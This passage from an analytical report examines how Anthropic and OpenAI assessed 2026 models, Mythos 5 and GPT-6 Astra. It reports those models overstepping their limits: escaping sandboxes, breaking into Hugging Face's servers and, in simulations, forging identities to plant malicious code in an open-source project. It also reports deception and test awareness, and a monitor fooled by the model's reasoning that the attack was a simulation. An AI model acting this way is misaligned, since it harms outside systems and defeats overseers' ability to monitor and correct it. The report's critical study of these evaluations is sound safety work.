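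The incidents cast more doubt on Anthropic's assessment of the model's own behaviour. In April, Anthropic had rated the overall risk from misaligned models as "very low", though higher than before, and in June it kept that rating for Mythos 5. The rating concerns catastrophes, and none occurred. Anthropic had also warned in the June card that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals. But it admitted in September that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. At least two of the incidents happened between January and April, so transcripts of them existed when Anthropic made its June assessment, but nobody had noticed the incidents in them.

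Anthropic's tests also failed to reveal a problem with a choice it made in training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Staff found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now says that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour on real systems.

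Monitoring might not have compensated for this. When Anthropic ran one of its internal AI monitors on the record of the PyPI attack, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic hid Mythos 5's written reasoning, which had led the monitor to treat the attack as a simulation.

Anthropic responded by adding tests based on the incidents and signing an agreement for METR to investigate them, with access to transcripts and staff. In one new test, which could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Another test measured whether models tried to escape their sandbox, the sealed environment they work in. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. However, Anthropic reports in the system card for Mythos 5.1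 that an outside partner saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files that should have been out of reach. Anthropic rated the event as low in severity, but it suggests that a score of zero on a test does not rule out similar behavior elsewhere.

### The rating of Mythos 5.2

In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in a test with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

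If Anthropic was using the same scale as in June, the rating had worsened from "very low" to "low", even though the measured behaviour was about 12 times better. That could make sense, because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves, and because the summer's incidents gave Anthropic reason to trust its own tests less. But the two ratings are hard to tell apart. In June, Anthropic wrote "low" in the summary of the Mythos 5 card and "very low" in the body, and took 16 days to correct the summary.

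A rate of 3.1% is also not negligible for a model that works unattended. Over 100 independent scenarios like those in the test, the chance of at least one crossing would be about 96%. The chance should be lower in ordinary work, which offers fewer opportunities for a crossing than a sandbox with deliberate holes.

Mythos 5.2 could also leave its sandbox more often in real use than the 3.1% rate Anthropic measured. It more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In a small experiment by peralice, Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, cheated far less often when the prompt revealed that the task was part of a benchmark. If Mythos 5.2 recognised the weakened sandbox as a test, it may likewise have left it less often than it would in real work.

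## GPT-6 Astra: deciding that a danger threshold had been crossed

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, because of its hacking ability. OpenAI first said that Astra might have reached the threshold, and 25 days later said that it had. It made these decisions within weeks of learning that other OpenAI models had attacked a real company, a discovery that also led Anthropic to search its test records.

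### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never planned to release, with some of their safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but according to OpenAI's technical report, they got out through an unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems and ran their own code on 41 servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own tests four days later. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning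 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged related activity on 27 June, but that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

The attack raised doubts about OpenAI's earlier decision to rate Sol High rather than Critical. OpenAI had based that rating on tests against the Chromium and Firefox browsers, where it found that Sol could produce the building blocks of an exploit but not a complete one on its own. OpenAI also reported in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model had been unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Days later, Sol agents took part in an end-to-end attack on a real company, though their part was fairly small. The research model did most of the work, and the one Sol agent that got code running on a Hugging Face server was repeating an attack that other agents had already used.

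The research model is the harder case. OpenAI's framework covers agents used only inside the company if they substantially extend what its models can do, yet OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has designated Critical, which implies that it had not already given the research model that rating. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, which may have made a rating seem unnecessary.

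OpenAI says Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. However, in a separate test on 19 July, another model from Astra's family used material that earlier agents had left behind to gain administrator access to OpenAI's own package service. OpenAI therefore had some warning of what models in that family could do before it tested Astra.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may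 have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risk.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) described the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. Forlini also wrote that OpenAI had already determined Astra was Critical, but OpenAI wrote in its own post only that Astra "may" be.

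OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and rated Astra Critical on 1 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later.

It is unclear how much of the pause was due to the safety framework. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to make its systems more secure. It gave the pause's length but not its dates, so the pause may have begun before anyone suspected that Astra was Critical. The suspicion did lead directly to other measures. OpenAI already required monitoring when models of Sol's ability or higher used tools in reinforcement learning and evaluations, and on 7 August it extended that requirement to all tool use by Astra.

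The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI slowed work on Astra but never halted it. It could argue that the clause did not apply in August, because Astra did not yet have the Critical rating, and that by September the new requirements were in place. The framework gives this argument some support, since it separately requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical. But on this reading, a developer that "cannot rule out" that its model is Critical takes many precautions without having to take the strictest one, halting development.

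OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it had still only promised the update, so it chose Astra's safeguards without a published Critical standard to measure them against.

### A perfect score on old flaws

The first piece of evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even on its lowest reasoning setting. This benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix that Chrome's developers wrote, and must turn the flaw into a working attack. It has five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if any of them succeeds.

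OpenAI warns that contamination may have inflated this score, because Astra may have read about some of the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, a publicly catalogued one from 2023, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to complete the attack. Exploiting a remembered flaw takes skill, but it is much weaker evidence of how Astra would do against software whose flaws nobody has published. Even without contamination, the benchmark would test only part of what the threshold describes, because it gives the model the flaw to exploit, while a Critical model must also find the flaw.

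OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra completed attacks much more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens, the units of text that models read and write. It also found two unreported flaws and used them in its attacks. These discoveries are more relevant to the threshold than the score, because Astra had to find the flaws itself. But the whole set covers only one piece of software.

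Astra scored far lower on ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI's agents had been trying to solve when they attacked Hugging Face. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports a score of 42.4%. ExploitGym has 869 challenges, covering ordinary programs and the core of the Linux operating system as well as V8. Its scoring is also stricter, because a separate AI agent checks that the model exploited the intended flaw. The substitution Astra made on ExploitBench would therefore score nothing. The stricter scoring and wider range of software may explain part of the gap.

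Four other tests show how far Astra had moved beyond Sol. OpenAI ran the first two and the security company Irregular ran the others.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | Breaking software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench | Working out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
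| FrontierCyber | Attacking real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Average success in long, multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |

Sandbox Bench has received less attention than ExploitBench but is better evidence for the threshold, because only one of the flaws it uses had been reported before. Contamination is unlikely to explain the SRE-Bench result, since that benchmark is built from private programs.

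### The browser and the operating system

The strongest evidence comes from trials in which OpenAI told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used, hardened software. Human researchers usually direct an AI agent in this kind of work by suggesting where to look and stopping it from following dead ends. In these trials, OpenAI's experts could supervise for safety and confirm the results, but could not give Astra ideas or influence its research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools and web access, and could run up to 64 subagents, which are extra copies of itself working on parts of the problem.

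Astra produced a complete attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public one. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating-system trial, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find several previously unknown flaws and use one in a working attack. The attack gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, so an attacker would first need another way to get access to the machine.

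After 29 hours, Astra had succeeded only against a weaker target than OpenAI intended, so the experts' intervention made the final result more convincing. It still seems fair to say that Astra broke the public version "without human intervention", because the experts corrected the target and did not help with the attack, although the strictest reading of that phrase would rule out even the correction. OpenAI could have avoided the question by starting a fresh run against the stable release.

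These trials also show that OpenAI applies its threshold somewhat consistently. OpenAI said it kept Sol below Critical because the model failed to produce a complete browser attack, and Astra produced one. OpenAI appears to have used this as a practical test for both models, although the framework does not mention it.

### What Irregular found

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the main outside test of the model's hacking ability. The FrontierCyber benchmark uses current, off-the-shelf products with no planted flaws. Astra solved 38% of the challenges, up from 15% for Sol. It found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a browser's JavaScript engine and a modern mobile phone.

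Irregular sorts its challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Because it did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, the labels are a rough guide to difficulty for a model. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group, Elite. Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In the browser challenge, Irregular had switched off the sandbox, a layer that contains the damage from a successful attack. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it.

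When Irregular tested both models on the same challenges, Astra's success rate was about two and a half times Sol's. That comparison uses Sol's score of 15% on a newer version of the benchmark. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had reported a score of 19 of 197, or about 10%, on the earlier version. Comparing Astra's new score with Sol's old one would make it look as if the success rate had almost quadrupled.

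Irregular's finding about hardened targets seems to conflict with OpenAI's trials, in which Astra broke the official release of a browser. The two companies may have meant different things by "hardened", or the results may have differed because OpenAI let Astra use the web, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. More computing power could also have helped, since AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability. OpenAI has not named its targets because doing so could endanger systems that still have the flaws. That is a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders cannot judge how hard the targets were without knowing what they were.

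When OpenAI announced its suspicion in August, it promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra's capabilities. By late October, AISI had published cyber capability evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but the only study it had published on Astra was about how the model behaves in simulations. AISI may have tested Astra's capabilities without publishing the results.

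### Do two targets make "many"?

The first way to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold requires working exploits for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". There is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit such flaws by itself. The evidence that it can do so in "many" such systems is weaker, and depends on what one counts.

Counted strictly, Astra broke two hardened critical systems, one browser and one operating system. A more generous count adds several products in Irregular's tests and ten targets in Sandbox Bench, but these don't clearly qualify as hardened critical systems. OpenAI says the software in Sandbox Bench is only a first layer of defence, with stronger ones behind it, and Irregular found no success against fully hardened targets.

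Two successes in two attempts say little about other systems. Suppose OpenAI had drawn its two targets at random from all hardened systems, and Astra could break a share s of them. The chance of two successes would be s². Setting this at 5% gives the lowest share that the result leaves plausible:

s = √0.05 ≈ 22%

So even under these favourable assumptions, Astra might break only 22% of hardened systems. The true uncertainty is larger, because the targets were not a random sample and OpenAI does not give the total number of trials. But 22% of several thousand systems would still be many, and OpenAI's wording doesn't require a model to break most hardened systems. The claim could therefore be true, even though two trials can't establish it.

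There is also reason to give browsers and operating systems extra weight, because they are among the most heavily attacked software in the world and their makers spend a great deal on defending them. A model that can break them can probably break many products with weaker defences. Both also run on an enormous number of machines, including some in hospitals and power companies. However, Astra had the source code for both, and researchers have published a great deal about how to attack them, so success there may not carry over to industrial equipment that runs on closed, unfamiliar software.

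OpenAI's second route to Critical is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. Astra completed nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, which suggests that it can do the planning, but Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets is also evidence against Astra meeting this route. The Hugging Face attack is closer to this route, but other models carried it out. OpenAI (2026) took that attack as proof that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing their source code. OpenAI does not state which route Astra met, although its summary of the finding follows the description of the first.

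The rating was therefore a judgment. The framework allows this, since it requires OpenAI's reviewers to weigh all the available evidence, including how reliable each test is. The system card gives numerical thresholds for four biology tests related to the Critical level, and Astra was below all of them. It gives none for cybersecurity, so an outsider could agree that Astra was much more dangerous than Sol and still not know what result would have kept Astra's rating at High.

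### What "cannot rule out" commits a developer to

When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it suspected Astra was Critical, it did not yet have enough evidence to conclude that it was. Waiting for proof would have meant continuing to work under the old safeguards, while acting too early would probably have caused an unnecessary delay at worst.

A simple calculation shows when this is worth doing. Let p be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of the precautions, and H the harm they would prevent on average if it has. The precautions are worth their cost when

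p > C / H

If precautions cost $500 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm, the developer should take them once the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 5%. These figures are invented, but the result would be similar for any danger that would cost much more than the delay. Waiting until that chance exceeds 50% would be far too late.

OpenAI has not said how likely it must be that a model has crossed the threshold before it acts. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would cover almost every strong model, including Sol. OpenAI wrote that benchmarks could not capture every way people might use Sol or combine it with other tools, yet it still rated that model High. With Astra, by contrast, the early results were strong enough to worry OpenAI's experts. The rule is therefore cautious once a developer applies it, but the developer decides when to start applying it.

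Deciding that a threshold has been crossed burdens the developer immediately. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the security work, without giving a total. It estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Some of this would have been necessary after the Hugging Face attack anyway, so it is impossible to say how much of the expense and delay the Astra decision caused.

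Rivals kept working in the meantime. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic says its own safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra also affect users. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that they would block some legitimate work by organisations trying to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

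These costs affect how thoroughly a developer wants to test. If it only has to act once danger is proven, it can delay the expense by testing less. A "cannot rule out" standard should reverse this incentive, because a developer that tests poorly can rule out less. The standard did not fully have that effect with Astra, because it was strong test results that prompted concern. A company that had given the model less time, fewer tools and no subagents might have seen nothing alarming and kept the model at High.

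## GPT-6 Astra: showing that the safeguards were good enough

Once OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, it had to show that its safeguards were strong enough for that rating. OpenAI announced the rating on 1 September 2026, and wrote in the same post that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It considered two ways Astra could do severe harm by hacking. A malicious person could use it to attack well-defended systems, or the model could do something harmful that nobody had authorised. The second could happen inside OpenAI before any release, and OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards for a Critical model at that stage too.

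OpenAI made this claim while a new round of attacks on the safeguards was still under way. It probably had most of the results by then, since it reported them in the system card two days later.

### The evidence as a safety case

AISI says a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument that links the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the claim to a particular deployment context, and Astra has several. Ordinary users get the full set of safeguards, approved security professionals get a version that refuses less, and OpenAI's own staff also use the model.

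OpenAI published a summary of its safeguards instead of a safety case. The summary contains most of the parts of a safety case, and the table arranges them in that form.

| Claim | Public evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | The six claims below | OpenAI has not said how much risk is acceptable |
| Misuse: Astra refuses harmful hacking requests | It refused 91.5% of jailbreak prompts | Attackers can keep trying |
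| Misuse: monitors block harmful answers that get past the refusals | Several layers of monitoring | The same trick might fool both the model and the monitors |
| Misuse: universal jailbreaks are very hard to find | A large automated search, and attacks by four private firms | OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks |
| Misuse: only trustworthy people get the less restricted version | Identity checks and account security | No reported test of whether an impostor could get in |
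| Unauthorised action: Astra stays within its limits | A honeypot test and a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks | Astra attacked outside targets in AISI's simulations |
| Unauthorised action: monitoring stops Astra if it oversteps | Automatic monitoring of its reasoning and actions | The monitor may act too late |

Most of this evidence compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra usually does better. That shows the safeguards have improved, but it doesn't show they are good enough, which is what OpenAI claims. Astra is also more dangerous, so it needs a lower failure rate to keep the risk at the same level. In Irregular's tests, Astra's attacks succeeded about two and a half times as often as Sol's. If each safeguard failure could therefore do two and a half times as much damage, halving the number of failures would still leave the total risk 25% higher than with Sol.

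### Refusing 91.5% of jailbreaks

OpenAI tested the model's refusals with a fixed set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with hacking. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of them (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and Sol refused 59%.

The comparison is biased in Astra's favor because AI attackers had written the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that it therefore expected those models to do badly. To test whether Astra had learned more than how to recognize familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. But the 91.5% figure combines both halves, so Astra's result on the unfamiliar prompts could be weaker.

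Hacking was also the area where Astra refused least reliably. It refused 94.7% to 98.3% of the jailbreaks in the four other sets, which covered biology and violence. In cyber conversations from real use, its average safety score was 0.970 out of 1, slightly lower than Sol's 0.983.

An attacker who fails can try again. Putting the 8.5% of prompts that Astra did not refuse into the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives the chance of at least one success in ten:

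1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

An attacker would need 26 prompts to have a 90% chance of at least one success against Astra, compared with five against Sol. That is a real improvement, but a simple program could send 26 prompts within minutes.

The formula treats each attempt as a new prompt drawn at random from a pool like OpenAI's. Most attackers would write worse prompts than an AI trained for the purpose, though they can learn from each refusal.

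More importantly, 91.5% is the refusal rate of the model alone. OpenAI switched off its other safeguards for this test, so an attacker who got past the refusals in the real product would still face the monitors. To illustrate how much a second layer can matter, suppose the monitors catch 99% (an invented figure) of the harmful answers that the model gives, and that they fail independently of the model. The chance of success per attempt would then fall from 8.5% to 0.085%.

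| Attempts | Sol, refusals only | Astra, refusals only | Astra with the invented monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% | 0.085% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 59% | 0.8% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 8% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 57% |

The last column is accurate only if the two layers have different weaknesses. If disguising an intrusion as routine maintenance fools both the model and the monitors, the monitors add almost no protection. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely, but it does not describe doing the same for hacking.

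### The layers behind the refusals

Astra has the same kind of two-stage monitor as GPT-5.5, in which a fast classifier passes relevant conversations to a second model that can block answers. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on Astra's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the output until another check finishes.

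OpenAI reports one test of these system safeguards in its later appendix on Dots, the personal agents that run on Astra. The safeguards blocked 92% of exploit development and red-teaming, and 85% of high-risk cyber activity in the baseline configuration. The 85% is well below the invented 99%, but the two are not directly comparable, because the test was not a jailbreak test and Astra itself may have refused some of the requests that the safeguards did not block.

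OpenAI's threat model includes patient attackers who avoid obviously harmful requests by splitting an attack into permissible steps and spreading them over several sessions or accounts. For accounts it considers risky, OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests and gives the monitors more of the user's earlier activity. These measures are sensible, but OpenAI does not report how many harmful steps a determined attacker would complete before it noticed.

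OpenAI relaxes the safeguards for approved security professionals through a programme called Daybreak Blue, because they need to prove that a flaw is exploitable before they can persuade others to fix it. In OpenAI's test, Astra completes 2.4% of requests for such demonstrations under its normal safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. A stolen approved account could therefore be more useful to an attacker than a good jailbreak. OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat model, requires individual members to turn on stronger account security, and at launch gave access to only a small group. It does not report having testers try to join under a false identity or take over a member's account.

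### The search for universal jailbreaks

To test how well the safeguards resisted universal jailbreaks, OpenAI first tried the jailbreaks it already knew and systematic variations of them. None produced a working exploit on ExploitBench, the set of known browser flaws on which Astra had scored 100% without safeguards.

OpenAI also used AI to search for new attack methods. One measured part of this automated testing took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one graphics processor for almost 23 years. The figure counts only the computing power used by the model under attack, not by the attackers. OpenAI had reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours for GPT-5.6, but it says its newer attackers find more with the same computing power. GPU-hours measure only the amount of searching, and a good attacker might find weaknesses that a poor one would miss even with far more computing power.

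The search found new jailbreaks that made Astra help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and was still testing those protections when it published the system card. The attackers in the search had an advantage over outsiders because they could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies.

Four private red-teaming firms found no qualifying jailbreak, meaning one that unlocked behaviour OpenAI's policies block and left the model skilled enough to do the task. The second condition is reasonable because some jailbreaks make a model much worse at the task. The firms could see which of their attempts each safeguard had blocked, so they had more information than a real attacker would, though apparently less than OpenAI's own team.

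This clean result is hard to interpret because outsiders can't apply the 3/n rule without knowing how many hours the firms spent, which OpenAI doesn't report.

The system card also doesn't mention any attack on these safeguards by AISI, which had found universal jailbreaks for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. AISI did test Astra, but OpenAI reports only AISI's work on the model's own behaviour and on how easily people could monitor it. AISI may have attacked the misuse safeguards without OpenAI mentioning it. If it didn't, the public case for OpenAI's most dangerous model lacks the outside test on which its two predecessors did worst.

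SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's safeguards in biology. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. The tradeoff was that Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. The test provides little evidence about hacking, but it is relevant to the top claim because OpenAI rates Astra High in biology.

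Astra's answers scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety in OpenAI's own test of severe biology requests. Much of the gap with SecureBio's 82.9% may come from different views of what a model should refuse. SecureBio had also noted when it assessed Sol that the answers a model gives can vary a lot in how dangerous they are. Still, a safeguard that scores almost perfectly against its developer's policy can score much lower against an independent expert's list.

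Neither of OpenAI's two pathways clearly covers prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack someone else's AI agent. The user intends no harm, and the model may treat the hidden instructions as legitimate. The security company Gray Swan estimated that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27% against Sol. Gray Swan's tests included data theft and system compromise, so prompt injection may be a third pathway to severe harm.

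### The honeypot test

OpenAI's main evidence that Astra stays within its limits is a test based on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the benchmark behind that attack, and planted a second copy of each answer in nearby infrastructure. Stealing that copy was about as hard as solving one of the benchmark's easier problems, but the agent had no authority to attack the infrastructure.

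Astra never attacked the honeypot, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of cases. OpenAI has published several figures for how often Sol went after it:

| Source | Sol's rate | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| Post of 1 September | 56% | "attempted to access those targets" |
| System card, 3 September | 55.4% | "mounted a substantial attack" |
| Launch page | 48% | "went beyond the authorized target" |
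| Updated test, 22 September | 59.6% and 53.0% | attempted, and succeeded |

The 48% figure comes from a table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, where it is 48.2%. OpenAI has not explained why it is lower than the other figures. The most likely reason is that they count attempts and this one counts successes. In the updated test, attempts exceeded successes by 6.6 percentage points, which is similar to the 7.2-point difference between 55.4% and 48.2%. Either way, Sol often attacked the honeypot and Astra never did.

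OpenAI says it did not train Astra on honeypots like these, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. If so, Astra generalised from that training to a new situation, which is better evidence than good behaviour on a familiar exercise. But OpenAI's account of the test doesn't include the number of runs behind the zero result, so it is unclear how high the true rate of misbehaviour could be. Astra's reasoning also often touched on whether the task was impossible on purpose, and a model that suspects a trap has an extra reason to behave well.

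Two other tests began just after something had blocked the model's work. In the first, another AI model had refused permission for an action. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the second, the model had run into a warning or an access error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but the results show that Astra sometimes looks for a way around a block.

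### The simulated coding tasks

OpenAI also tested how Astra would behave in everyday work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra write a new one. Another AI model imitated the tools, so nothing Astra did affected real systems. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data or disabling a monitoring system.

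Astra received 34 ratings of 3 or higher and Sol received 73. Neither received a 4. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications, and Astra took the service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra changed a script that allowed deployments only from reviewed code. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol, but did better in most other categories.

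The rate of 34 in 54,218 is about one in 1,600. If customers gave Astra a million similar tasks, it would take about 630 such actions. Few would be catastrophic, but this kind of overreach could do serious damage in some systems.

This is better evidence than the honeypot in some ways, because the tasks were real and OpenAI had not designed them to look tempting. A judge asked to tell the original run from Astra's simulated one chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. But Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

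Some of the fall in flags could mean that the monitor missed more, because it judged behaviour partly by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. This is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because many serious actions would be visible without the reasoning.

The coding simulation also covers only the last turn of tasks that OpenAI's staff had set. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents worked for days and reused one another's discoveries. The simulation would not reveal that kind of failure. OpenAI is developing tests of how agents influence each other, and Astra did well in an early one.

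### What AISI and Apollo found

AISI created a test that resembled the summer's incidents more closely. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra could solve each challenge honestly, give up, or attack outsiders.

It attacked outsiders in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions did not mention internet access. In some cases it invented fake identities, made useful contributions to an open-source project to gain its developers' trust, and then tried to get malicious code accepted. Everything was simulated, so no real project was harmed. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to two of 500 runs.

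Two in 500 sounds reassuring, but developers run many agents at once. About 700 took part in the Hugging Face attack. If each of 700 agents had an independent 0.4% chance of attacking an outsider, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.996^700 ≈ 94%

AISI chose situations likely to provoke such attacks, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower. But OpenAI runs the same kind of hacking challenges when it tests its models.

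Astra often asked for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, even in some cases where its reasoning had identified them as automated. It also frequently considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, which AISI was still investigating. AISI noted that other companies' models, including Anthropic's, had wrongly called their surroundings simulated before attacking real systems.

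In another AISI test, Astra never sabotaged AI safety research without being told to. But AISI's supply-chain result conflicts with the idea that Astra had learned to respect limits in general. In both that test and the honeypot test, the model faced a very hard hacking problem and had an easier, unauthorised way around it. Astra never used the unauthorised route in the honeypot test, but used it 12% of the time in the supply-chain test.

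Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticised OpenAI for leaving these findings out of its launch announcement, which presented Astra as far better behaved than Sol. The omission matters because far more people read a launch announcement than a system card. However, OpenAI did publish the findings in the system card, and security vendors like Socket have an interest in drawing attention to such attacks.

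Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage over three days. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs with a prompt explaining that inaccurate data would cause harm.

By the 3/n rule, those 20,000 runs would put the true rate below 0.015% if Astra behaved the same way in tests as in real use. Apollo had reason to doubt that it did. Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest setting. Given how often this happened and how little time it had, Apollo concluded that the low rates did "not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned.

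### The corrections of 9 September

Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the alignment part of the system card. It added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh the clean results alongside the remaining failures, the evidence of test awareness and the limits of monitoring. It noted that the honeypot test involved only two planted services in unusually hard challenges, so its result of zero is weak evidence about other tasks. It also clarified which tests it had built after Astra's training ended.

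The corrections changed no results, and OpenAI did not revise its conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient. But they add important limits on what the results prove, which OpenAI stated only after announcing the zero twice. If the Safety Advisory Group knew about these limits before the release, the corrections affected only the public version; otherwise, the group may have given the zero too much weight.

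### When the model oversteps

If Astra does something unauthorised, OpenAI's second line of defence is a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a session. The monitor doesn't approve each step before the model takes it, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. Coverage also varies by product. Some requests from software developers carry no lasting conversation identifier, and for those the monitor can raise an alert but can't stop the session automatically.

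OpenAI says monitoring can't replace good behaviour by the model itself, and it cited Astra's alignment results to justify releasing the model despite the weaker monitoring. The case for the second pathway therefore rests mainly on tests of Astra's behaviour, including the kind that Apollo considered weak evidence.

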